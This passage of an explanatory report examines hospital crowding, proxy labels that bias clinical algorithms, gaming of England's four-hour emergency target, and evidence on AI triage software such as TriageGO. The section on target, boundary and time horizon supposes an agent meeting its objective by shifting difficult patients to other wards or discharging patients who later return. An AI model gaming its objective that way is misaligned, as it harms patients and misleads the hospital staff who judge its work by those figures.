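Some of these shorter stays may be harmless, because patients who are ready to leave intensive care often have to wait there for a ward bed, and staff may move them out faster when the unit fills up. But moving out patients who were ready to leave would not explain why more patients came back. It is less clear whether early discharge also causes deaths, and *The Effect of Team Census on Outcomes in Trauma Patients* describes the earlier evidence on deaths as inconclusive.

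When the ward for a patient's specialty is full, a hospital may put the patient in another specialty's bed, which researchers call off-service placement. This is similar to merging two radiologists' reading lists, but beds are harder to share because the patient's doctors stay based on their own ward and have to walk to the patient.

Song, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity Pooling in Hospitals*, studied a large academic hospital that placed 19.6% of its medical and surgical patients off service, in wards meant for other specialties. Off-service placement lengthened the rest of a patient's stay by 22.8% and made readmission within 30 days 13.1% more likely. They found no significant effect on deaths or rapid response calls. Distance from the specialty's home ward was a major reason for the longer stays, while nurses' lack of experience with the specialty did not seem to matter.

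Simply comparing patients placed elsewhere with those who weren't could mislead, because bed managers choose whom to move and may pick healthier patients. Song and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects where a patient is placed but influences the patient's outcome only through that placement. Data can't fully confirm that it has no other influence. For example, a crowded ward affects where the next patient goes but may also slow everyone's care.

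Placing some patients off service, in beds meant for another specialty, also appears to lengthen the stays of patients in the right beds. Lim, Song and Yang (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Capacity Pooling in Hospitals*, estimate that when the share of patients placed off service rises by 10 percentage points, correctly placed patients stay 10.9% longer. Suppose a hospital with 100 patients goes from 20 off service to 30. The ten who move would use extra bed time equal to about two average stays, and the 70 still in the right beds would use nearly eight. Most of the extra bed time would then come from patients whom a bed manager has no reason to think about. The estimate for correctly placed patients is less certain than the one for off-service patients because it depends on more indirect statistical methods, and because pressure on a hospital could both increase misplacement and slow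 everyone's treatment.

### From the ward back to the ambulance

Nurse shortages on wards also affect the emergency department. Across 335 hospitals in Florida, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, admitted patients waited there about 20 minutes longer for a bed where ward nurses had heavier caseloads, according to EconoTimes' *Lower Hospital Nurse Caseloads Linked to 20-Minute Shorter ED Boarding*. The hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected the wait.

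Boarding in turn affects people who have not yet reached the hospital. In a British study by Cameron, Wood and Howlett (2026), every five extra medical patients boarding in a typical 25-bed emergency department were associated with ambulance responses about 8 minutes slower for category 2 calls, which include suspected strokes and heart attacks, and about 52 minutes slower for the less urgent category 3 calls. An earlier version of the analysis put these delays at 12 and 39 minutes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Every four hours that a patient boarded was also associated with 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards, which leaves fewer beds for the next patients and causes more boarding. The researchers reject the argument that boarding can't be so bad if every hospital does it, and compare boarding to smoking in the 1950s.

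Several large studies link these waits to deaths. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) covered admissions from every major emergency department in England over two years. Patients who waited six to eight hours had a death rate 8% higher than expected, or one extra death for every 82 patients delayed, according to JournalFeed's *Is Delayed Admission Deadly?*. In Relias Media's *Long Waits Raise Risk of Death for Admitted Patients*, Moulton said that cause and effect is very difficult to prove here, but he still favours keeping stays in the department below five or six hours.

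*Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* (Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies, found an average death rate of 10.2% among patients who did not board and 4.8% in the four-hour group. This doesn't show that boarding saves lives, because the groups come from different studies with different patients, and hospitals may well find beds first for those most likely to die. The rate for 12-hour boarding was 21.8%, but it fell to 3.9% when the researchers left out a single study.

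Crowding in a department is a more useful measure of the burden on others than how long each patient waited. Researchers looked at crowding in 134 British emergency departments in March 2025. For every 10% increase in occupancy, an admitted patient's chance of dying within 28 days rose by 1%, according to Hits Radio's *Overcrowding in A&E's 'increases risk of death'*.

These burdens fall unequally. Singh and Venkataramani (2022), in *Rationing by Race*, studied 107,000 admissions to two hospitals in the south-eastern United States. As the hospitals filled up, deaths rose among Black patients but not among White patients. Sick Black patients waited longer for a bed than healthy White patients, however full the hospitals were. On average, staff also gave Black patients less urgent triage scores, and as occupancy rose, those scores diverged further from a measure of risk based on patients' chronic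 conditions.

Faster discharge can also move work and risk out of the hospital. In spring 2020, English hospitals cleared beds for Covid-19 patients by discharging about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, some of them untested. The High Court later ruled the government's policy unlawful because it had ignored the risk that patients without symptoms could infect other residents. The number of outbreaks these discharges started is still disputed. The burden on families is harder to trace because hospitals record bed-days and readmissions, but not the time relatives take off work to look after patients.

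### Nursing time and care left undone

A nurse with more patients has less time for each one. In a 2002 study of surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways. In a 2011 study, Jack Needleman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing shifts within one large US hospital. Each shift a patient spent on an understaffed unit was associated with a 2% higher risk of death, and each shift with unusually high patient turnover with a 4% higher risk. The turnover finding is especially relevant to bed management because admissions and discharges take up nursing time that other patients on the ward would otherwise get.

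In *Exploring the Nature and Impact of Nurse Workload on Care*, a study of clinics and hospitals with few resources, nurses describe how attending to some patients delayed care for others. On one afternoon shift, nurses moved most of their patients to another ward to relieve crowding. The transfers took until about five o'clock, and every patient due medication got it late. Another nurse was handing out medicines when a patient called. By the time the nurse reached him, his blood sugar was dangerously low.

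Researchers call such omissions missed care, or care left undone. This is a form of rationing, since a nurse who cannot do everything has to choose what to skip. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*, a review, cites evidence that patients who develop sepsis in hospital wait up to 3.6 hours longer for treatment as wards fill up, and that wards with more registered nurses less often fail to respond to very abnormal vital signs. Some of the choices are sensible. Research cited in *The Effect of Team Census* found that on busy days, doctors in children's intensive-care units shortened their discussions of the less sick children but not of the sickest.

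Hospitals have records of only some of these choices. Nurses record when they give an antibiotic, so a late dose shows up in the record, but a conversation that never took place usually doesn't. Software that estimates workload from past records may therefore treat work that nurses had no time for as work that nobody needed. A manager who set staffing by those estimates would then plan for too few nurses.

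### Why cause is hard to establish

*ICU Admission Control*, which covers more than 190,000 hospital stays, explains that researchers can't ethically assign patients to intensive care at random, so they have to study the decisions doctors actually made. Doctors admit the patients who look sickest, and records capture only part of what doctors see. Comparing admitted patients with the rest can therefore make intensive care look useless or even harmful when it helps.

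Crowding poses a different problem, because its causes can also harm patients directly. A flu outbreak fills beds, puts nurses off sick and brings in more seriously ill patients, so outcomes would get worse even if no patient took anything from another. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same hospital at different hours, since small changes in occupancy are hard to predict and have little to do with who falls ill. Singh and Venkataramani did this, but their conclusion requires that Black patients did not arrive sicker, relative to White patients, when the hospital was full. They compared vital signs, other illnesses and reasons for admission, and found no such change. An unrecorded difference could still have biased their result, but only if it varied with occupancy and differed by race.

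Burden shifting also distorts comparisons between patients who get help and those who do not. In the earlier queueing example with 20% of scans flagged, a researcher who compared flagged with unflagged patients would credit the software with saving 114 minutes per flagged patient. The true saving was 91 minutes, and the other 23 were extra waiting for the unflagged patients. Randomising individual patients would not solve this, since both groups would still share one radiologist. Researchers would have to randomise whole wards or hospitals and measure what happened to everyone in them.

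## What happens when the system optimises a stand-in for need?

Hospital records show the care patients received, which may differ from the care they needed. Developers train software on these records to predict an outcome, called the label. Nobody records need as a number, so the label is a proxy, such as next year's medical bills or the length of a hospital stay. The allocation rule then uses the predicted proxy as if it measured need.

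Random errors in a proxy favour no particular group, but errors fall on one group when its circumstances change the proxy without changing the need. Suppose two people each need $10,000 of care in a year. One gets all of it, but the other cannot take time off work and gets only $8,000 worth. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rank the second person lower. At that rate, the second person would have to need $12,500 of care to get the same score as the first. More data would not help, because the model is already right about spending. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, call this label bias, where the label does not mean the same thing for all patients.

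### Predicting cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The study used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

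The software did not use race. It took a year of insurance claims and predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If *R* is the score, *C* the cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, then

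$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Both can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including poor access to transport, job demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

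A hospital that checked only the number of Black patients selected would have missed the problem, because they looked over-represented: they made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share above the threshold to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match that figure, because the swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have. To test what a real model could do, the researchers trained three new ones that differed only in the label they predicted.

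| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the system to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, which seems a good trade-off for a programme meant to help sick people.

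Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a label that combined health with cost, which cut Black patients' excess illness at a given score by 84%. This was an experiment, and the paper describes a wider fix only as a goal. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Government Technology. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, which was true, but the bias came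 from those accurate cost predictions.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later compared the same three labels using a different statistical test. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly with either cost label, but not with the chronic conditions label. Chronic conditions are still an imperfect label, because a condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness.

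### Discharge help for patients who were already leaving

To shorten hospital stays, data scientists at University of Chicago Medicine planned to predict which patients could leave earliest and give each of them a case manager to remove anything that might delay discharge. *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* (Wood, 2018) reports that adding patients' zip codes to a model based on clinical data made the predictions more accurate, but patients from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to have longer predicted stays. Under this plan, the hospital would have sent its case managers mainly to richer, White patients.

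The hospital wanted shorter stays, so the label here was close to what it cared about. The mistake was to use a short predicted stay as a proxy for how much a case manager could help. Suppose one patient will stay for two days and a case manager could save two hours. Another will stay for eight days, and a case manager who finds a nursing-home place could save two days. Prioritising the shortest predicted stay helps the first patient and frees far less bed time than helping the second. Giving a monitored bed to the patient at highest risk, without asking how much the bed reduces that risk, is the same error. Neither published account reports how much time case managers save for different patients, so we can't tell whether the Chicago plan was efficient as well as unfair.

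The team noticed the problem before the plan took effect, and worked with the hospital's equity committee on a checklist for building and deploying models. Rajkomar and colleagues advise against relying on the removal of variables such as the zip code, because complex models can often infer a patient's group from other data and may predict worse for everyone with less information. For cases like this one, their paper discusses allocating case managers proportionately across groups, after adjusting for relevant differences such as other illnesses.

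### Who waits when a clinic overbooks

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two patients into one slot. Scheduling software predicts each patient's chance of turning up and looks for the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime.

Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, give an example with five patients and four half-hour slots. One patient is booked at 9:00, two at 9:30, one at 10:00 and one at 10:30. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of the five are 90% likely to attend and the other three only 50%. If the two reliable patients share a slot, both turn up and one has to wait 81% of the time, compared with 25% for two unreliable patients. The software therefore puts two unreliable patients in the shared slot and the third straight after them, where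 any delay is most likely to spill over.

An unreliable patient who does turn up waits 7.5 minutes on average. The reliable patient at 10:30 waits under 4 minutes, and the one at 9:00 never waits. The schedule is efficient because it assigns the risk of waiting to patients who probably will not come, but those who do come still bear it.

In the US, Black patients miss more appointments on average, for reasons that include poverty. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, used data from a large specialty clinic and found that standard scheduling methods made its Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. They proposed a different objective. Instead of minimising everyone's total waiting time, the software minimises the waiting time of the racial group that it expects to wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues compare this with three other remedies:

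| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard method | About 30% | None |
| Assume everyone is equally likely to attend | None | 14% |
| Predict attendance without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

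Removing social and economic data left a racial gap because patients' histories of missed appointments also correlate with race. The race-aware objective did better because it kept the accurate predictions and changed only how the software used them. It probably moved some waiting to non-Black patients. It also requires the clinic to use race openly, and whether that is lawful depends on the place and purpose. These results come from simulations and past clinic data, so a clinic that adopted the method might get different results.

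### The four-hour target

Staff can also end up pursuing a proxy without any software. Since 2010, major emergency departments in England have been expected to admit, discharge or transfer at least 95% of patients within four hours of arrival. The percentage stands in for prompt care, but it counts every patient equally and doesn't improve when staff treat someone who has already passed the deadline. Suppose a doctor becomes free when a patient with a sprained wrist has waited 3 hours 45 minutes and a confused older patient has waited 4 hours 30 minutes. Only seeing the patient with the sprained wrist first can improve the percentage, so software built to maximise it would always choose that patient.

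Staff responded to the four-hour deadline. In 2011–12 and 2012–13, more than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before it, according to the IFS, a British economic research institute. Staff may have hurried patients who would otherwise have waited longer, which was the point of the target, so the spike does not prove cheating. An economic analysis compared actual waits with an estimate of what they would have been without the target. It found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average, and that fewer of them died. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* notes that patients sometimes waited 12 hours before the target existed. When it came in, nearly twice as many patients waited over four hours as at the worst point of a difficult winter a decade later.

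One common way to game the target, according to the same BBC article, is to leave patients in queuing ambulances so that the clock does not start. Another is to move patients to an assessment unit just before the deadline. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported a Conservative Party claim that this was widespread. The party had obtained figures from 111 NHS trusts and said that patients spent an average of 17 hours in such units. The party had reasons to make the figures look bad, and some patients do need observation, so nobody can tell from the average how many moves were meant to beat the clock. The target seems to have shortened many waits and also rewarded some that only appeared shorter.

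In 2019, NHS England proposed replacing the four-hour target with several measures, including average time in the department, and tested them at 14 trusts. The government later decided to keep the target. By then, some of the best performers were still treating many patients just before the cut-off, according to HSJ's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es*. An average would remove the incentive to rush at four hours, but it can hide other problems. The King's Fund, a health think tank, illustrated this with four fictional departments, each badly run in a different way, that all had an average wait of 173 minutes.

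Real waiting times also look different when patients who went home are separated from those who were admitted. According to the Nuffield Trust, the median wait in March 2024 was 2 hours 37 minutes for patients who went home, less than half the median for those admitted. The admitted patients were probably sicker, though they also needed more tests and a free ward bed.

### Target, boundary and time horizon

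An objective can measure the wrong thing, as when cost was used to measure illness. It can also count only one unit's outcomes. An emergency department's figures look better when patients wait in ambulances outside, because the figures leave those patients out. Or an objective can stop counting outcomes too soon. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* gives an example from child protection, where officials want to reduce both the immediate danger to a child and the long-term risk of neglect. A model that predicts only one of these can be a bad guide to the other.

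Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. Suppose an agent's objective is to minimise the hours patients spend on a ward. Hours are the wrong target if the hospital wants patients to recover. If the hospital counts recoveries instead, the agent can still do well by sending its most difficult patients to another ward. If the count covers every ward, the agent can do well by discharging patients who look recovered on Friday and return on Tuesday. If the hospital also counts readmissions within 30 days, it still misses patients who go to a different hospital, which is the same boundary problem as with wards.

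The overbooking software has a similar problem because its objective covers only one clinic session, which leaves out the later effects of driving patients away. Shanklin and colleagues warn that patients who get poor service may find it harder or less appealing to come back. If they miss more appointments as a result, the software will rate them as even less reliable and give them worse slots.

### If every objective is a proxy

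A designer could reply that health has no single correct measure, so any number a system maximises is a proxy and open to the same criticisms. Even the expected benefit that Ferzana recommends cannot be observed directly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) accepts that measurement bias is inevitable, but considers it especially harmful when it skews the labels against a vulnerable group.

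Any label used to measure need is a proxy, but some proxies are better than others. In the care-management study, cost and chronic conditions were both defensible labels, and models trained on either predicted both outcomes reasonably well, yet they chose very different patients. When a hospital can easily switch to a label that tracks illness better, it has no good reason to keep the worse one. Leaving the choice of patients to clinicians does not avoid the problem, since the doctors in that study mostly followed the scores.

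One practical test is whether the conclusion holds with a different proxy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that treating one reasonable proxy as the truth is brittle, and may lead to approving a model that mainly predicts something it should not, such as race. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical software before deployment, sets conditions for the measure of need used in such a check. The measure must not be derived from the training label, a clinician must be able to defend it, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings would meet these conditions better than another measure based on bills, although people who rarely see a doctor have fewer readings.

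Even with better measurement, a hospital must decide which errors to accept. *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, by Goodman, Goel and Cullen, proposes a standard under which every identifiable group should gain something and benefits to one group should not offset harm to another. The Chicago plan might have failed this standard if sending case managers to richer patients took help away from poorer ones. Many useful systems would also fail it. For example, moving stroke patients up a reading list makes patients with other conditions wait a few minutes longer. A hospital that applied the standard strictly could hardly reorder a queue, so it has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and to whom.

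## What happened when hospitals used AI in emergency triage?

Some hospitals have given triage nurses software that recommends an urgency level for each patient. In a large study at three US emergency departments, nurses using it recognised more of the sickest patients and ranked many more people as minor cases. It is less clear whether this was good for the patients ranked lower.

### How TriageGO recommends a level

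The software in that study, TriageGO, was developed at Johns Hopkins University and now belongs to Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company owned by Danaher. Its developers wrote in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency doctors, that it was first used in 2017.

TriageGO uses information that triage nurses already collect: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates the chance that the patient will die in hospital or go to intensive care, the chance of emergency surgery, and the chance of admission to hospital (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*). According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, the model is a random forest, an older technique than a language model. It combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of simple questions,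 such as whether the heart rate is above 110. Each hospital has its own version of the model.

The software then turns the probabilities into a level from 1 to 5. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical illness or emergency surgery passes a set threshold. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. If the model gives the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia a 7% chance of needing intensive care and a 60% chance of admission, she is level 2 with a threshold of 5% but level 3 with a threshold of 10%.

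The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, along with a short explanation of what raised or lowered the patient's risk, and can accept it or choose another level.

ACEP Now describes hospitals' ability to adapt such tools to their own patients, resources and "operational objectives" as an advantage. But a hospital that raised its thresholds because it was short of beds would apply to all its patients at once the kind of downgrading that nurses sometimes do when a department is full.

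### Before and after at three departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to three emergency departments in one health system before and after the departments introduced TriageGO, covering 174,648 visits in total. Levin and colleagues later used the same data to estimate TriageGO's financial effects. The table combines results from both papers. The shares for triage levels 1 and 2 and for patients who left early are calculated from the published counts.

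| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Ranked level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Ranked level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Ranked level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Patients needing critical care who were ranked high | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median time to reach a care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Left before staff decided on discharge or admission | 2.3% | 2.2% |

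The most encouraging result is that nurses caught more of the critically ill while putting a smaller share of patients in the top two triage levels. Nurses can always catch more by ranking more people as urgent, but that makes the urgent queue longer. Here they seem to have become better at distinguishing critically ill patients from the rest.

The study had no comparison group, however, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before with the 180 days after. If those periods ran up to and from each launch, the researchers were comparing winter with summer at the first and last departments. Patients were also returning to hospitals after the worst of the pandemic, perhaps with more minor complaints. But their return can't easily explain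 the whole shift towards low levels, because visits rose by 7,840 and low-level rankings by 12,366. Even if every additional patient had a minor problem, that would not account for more than 4,500 of the added low rankings.

The shorter stays are less convincing. Adding patients with minor problems lowers the median stay even if nobody gets home sooner. Adjusting for confounders reduced the difference from 19 minutes to about 16. The 75th percentile stay fell much further, from 554 minutes to 496. Many patients who stay that long are probably waiting for a ward bed, which triage software can't do much about, so the supply of beds may have improved too.

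Results also differed between nurses who tended to agree with the tool and those who did not. The recommendations could have caused this difference, but nurses were not randomly assigned to follow them, so those who agreed may have had different experience, shifts or patients.

The tool's maker helped fund the study, and several of the researchers have worked for Beckman Coulter or Danaher. These ties make independent replication more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

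### The patients who moved down a level

Many of the extra patients at levels 4 and 5 would probably have been level 3 without the tool. There is a good argument for moving them, because nurses overestimate urgency far more often than they underestimate it. In a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 US hospitals, Sax and colleagues (2023) found overtriage in 28.9% of visits and undertriage in 3.3%.

Patients assigned a less urgent level sometimes have a shorter wait. Many departments treat patients at levels 4 and 5 in a fast-track area, often without using a bed, while level 3 patients join the main queue and tend to wait longer. Someone with a sprained wrist may therefore get home sooner as a level 4 than as a level 3, and also leave the main queue shorter for sicker patients. Because the fast track has its own capacity, moving patients there can reduce overall waiting, which reordering a single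 queue usually cannot do.

The main danger is that the patient gets less thorough care. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that the triage level also influences what kind of room a patient gets and whether a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant sees them. A man whose heart attack feels like indigestion might be seen quickly on the fast track by someone who expects nothing serious.

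The study's main safety figure can't rule this out. The share of critically ill patients whom nurses failed to rank high fell from 21.2% to 16.9%, but that figure counts a patient ranked level 3 the same as one ranked level 5. In an invented example with 1,000 critically ill patients in each period, nurses rank 212 too low before, all at level 3, and 169 too low afterwards, including 40 at level 4 or 5. The overall figure improves even though the most dangerous errors rise from none to 40. The true numbers may be reassuring. The definition of critical illness also leaves out a patient who goes home from the fast track and dies there two days later.

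The share of patients who left before staff reached a decision hardly changed. People who wait too long tend to walk out, so this is some evidence that lower-ranked patients didn't wait much longer.

The tool's promoters claim more than this evidence supports. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a notice for a webinar with one of the researchers, advertises the "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". But 18.7% is the relative fall in level 3's share of visits, from 48.8% to 39.7%. It compares two different sets of patients, so it doesn't count how many were reclassified, and it doesn't measure safety. In a better test, nurses would record their own triage level before seeing the tool's recommendation, and researchers would then track, for a few days after discharge, everyone the tool moved to a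 less urgent level.

Some of the burden may have moved to staff. Levin and colleagues report that the departments handled 9.6% more visits without more staff or space. They treat this as a gain in efficiency, but it also means that the same nurses and doctors saw more patients. They estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Hospital managers would probably see the gain as closer to the first estimate, which gives them a strong reason to use any time the software saves to treat more patients.

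### Whether the tool narrows racial gaps

Human triage is a low standard for judging whether AI treats racial groups equally. In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied 389,835 visits to a Boston emergency department. They matched patients on complaint, pain, vital signs, how and when they arrived, and recent visits. Black patients' odds of being ranked urgent (level 1 or 2) were 24% lower than those of similar White patients, and Hispanic patients' odds were 21% lower. If nurses ranked 37 of every 100 White patients as urgent, they would rank about 31 of every 100 similar Black patients as urgent.

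A difference in ranking is not necessarily a mistake, because the Black patients could have been less ill in ways the records don't show. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence against this explanation. Across 249,829 visits to seven departments, Black and Hispanic patients received less urgent scores than White patients, but doctors then evaluated them more intensively than White patients with the same main symptoms. That would be unexpected if they were less ill. In the study of more than five million visits, Black men were also 41% more likely than White women to be ranked too low, according to *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026).

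The evidence about sex is more mixed. In Boston, men had 16% higher odds of being ranked urgent than similar women. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of over 30,000 visits in Jerusalem, found no meaningful difference in how long men and women waited for triage. Both findings can be true, since a nurse can see two patients equally quickly and still rank them differently.

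*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether TriageGO reduced such gaps. The share of severely ill patients whom nurses correctly ranked high rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and by 2.4 points among White patients, according to AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*. AI CERTs sells professional certificates and gives neither the starting levels nor the margins of error, so these figures need checking against the original paper. If they are right and Black patients started behind, the gap narrowed considerably. The analysis also has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison.

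The outcomes the software learns to predict may also carry racial bias. Race is not among its inputs, but doctors decide who is admitted to hospital or transferred to intensive care. Coggan and colleagues found that Black patients' odds of admission were 26% lower than those of White patients with the same triage level and similar recorded illness. Since TriageGO uses the predicted chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5, it could learn to rank some Black patients lower because doctors admitted similar patients less often. This is the same problem as predicting cost in place of illness, and it would affect patients at those levels, whom the 7.7-point improvement doesn't cover.

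Hinson told ED Management, a trade publication, that an algorithm trained on decades of biased decisions can be expected to make similarly biased ones. He also pointed to gaps in patients' lists of medical problems, which software may treat as a sign of good health. To find out whether this happens with TriageGO, researchers would need to compare how often patients in each group moved down a level and what happened to them afterwards.

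### The Istanbul study

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits at a public hospital in Istanbul. Boğa divided 18,000 adults equally among three triage methods: the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester scale and Infermedica, AI software that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency level. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale (95% confidence interval 53% to 68% lower).

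It would be a remarkable finding, but the numbers behind it are very hard to believe. The paper's text and tables give no number of deaths, but the confidence interval allows a rough estimate. When deaths are fairly rare, the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of deaths in the two groups. An odds ratio of 0.39 with an interval from 0.32 to 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.098. That requires roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group, or about one death for every 23 patients.

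That death rate is far above normal for an emergency department. In Coggan and colleagues' Boston data, 61 patients died in the department in 389,835 visits, which is equivalent to about two deaths among 12,000 patients. The Boston data leave out visits with no vital signs recorded at triage, which probably removes some dying patients. But Boğa excluded anyone who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so deaths in Istanbul should also have been rare.

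The size of the effect is just as implausible. It would mean that waiting 20 minutes less, along with better ranking, prevented around 220 deaths among 6,000 patients who were stable on arrival, or one for every 27 patients. In the English study of delayed admissions, there was only one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours.

Other figures don't fit together either. Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group, and the paper reports error rates of 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70%. Each chart in a group of 300 counts for a third of a percentage point, so none of these rates can come from 300 charts. Every Infermedica patient gave a satisfaction score from 8 to 10, and every Manchester patient gave one from 6 to 8. Among thousands of people in a crowded emergency department, at least one Infermedica patient would probably have given a low score.

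The design would be a problem even if the figures were sound. Boğa calls the study randomised in some places and observational in others. An ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. Yet the hospital's standard method was a three-colour scale, and nurses were trained for the study to use three different systems. The share of patients in poor condition also differed, at 20.0% of the Manchester group and 9.9% of the Infermedica group, although the definition was supposed to be the same for everyone. Either the randomisation failed or the triage method influenced how staff classified patients, and either would undermine the comparison of deaths.

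The waiting times would be hard to interpret even in a well-run trial, because all three groups apparently shared the same doctors, so seeing one patient sooner could delay another. The average wait across the groups was 25 minutes. If it would have been 25 minutes without the software too, any waits the software shortened were offset by longer waits for other patients.

Boğa repeatedly and correctly warns that the study can't establish cause and effect, but this warning is too mild. The mortality result should carry no weight unless the underlying data are published and explain these inconsistencies.

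### What the reviews found

Very few studies test triage software on patients whose care it can affect. Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found only six eligible studies for their review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*. Most were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the study before the patients arrived, but staff used the software in real time in only two. One used it to take notes by voice, and the other to identify critically ill patients. The software for identifying critically ill patients cut the rate of triage errors from 1.2% to 0.9% at a single hospital. The review lists patient outcomes and fairness between groups as major gaps in the research. Only one of the six studies recorded waiting times, and it did not report an improvement.

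*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger review, with 27 studies, but it adds little evidence of this kind. In the four studies that the reviewers could combine, the software had an average AUC of 0.874, which means that it gave a patient who became critically ill a higher risk than one who did not about 87% of the time. That is good discrimination, but a hospital can't use it alone to decide where to set the threshold or to judge whether patients do better.

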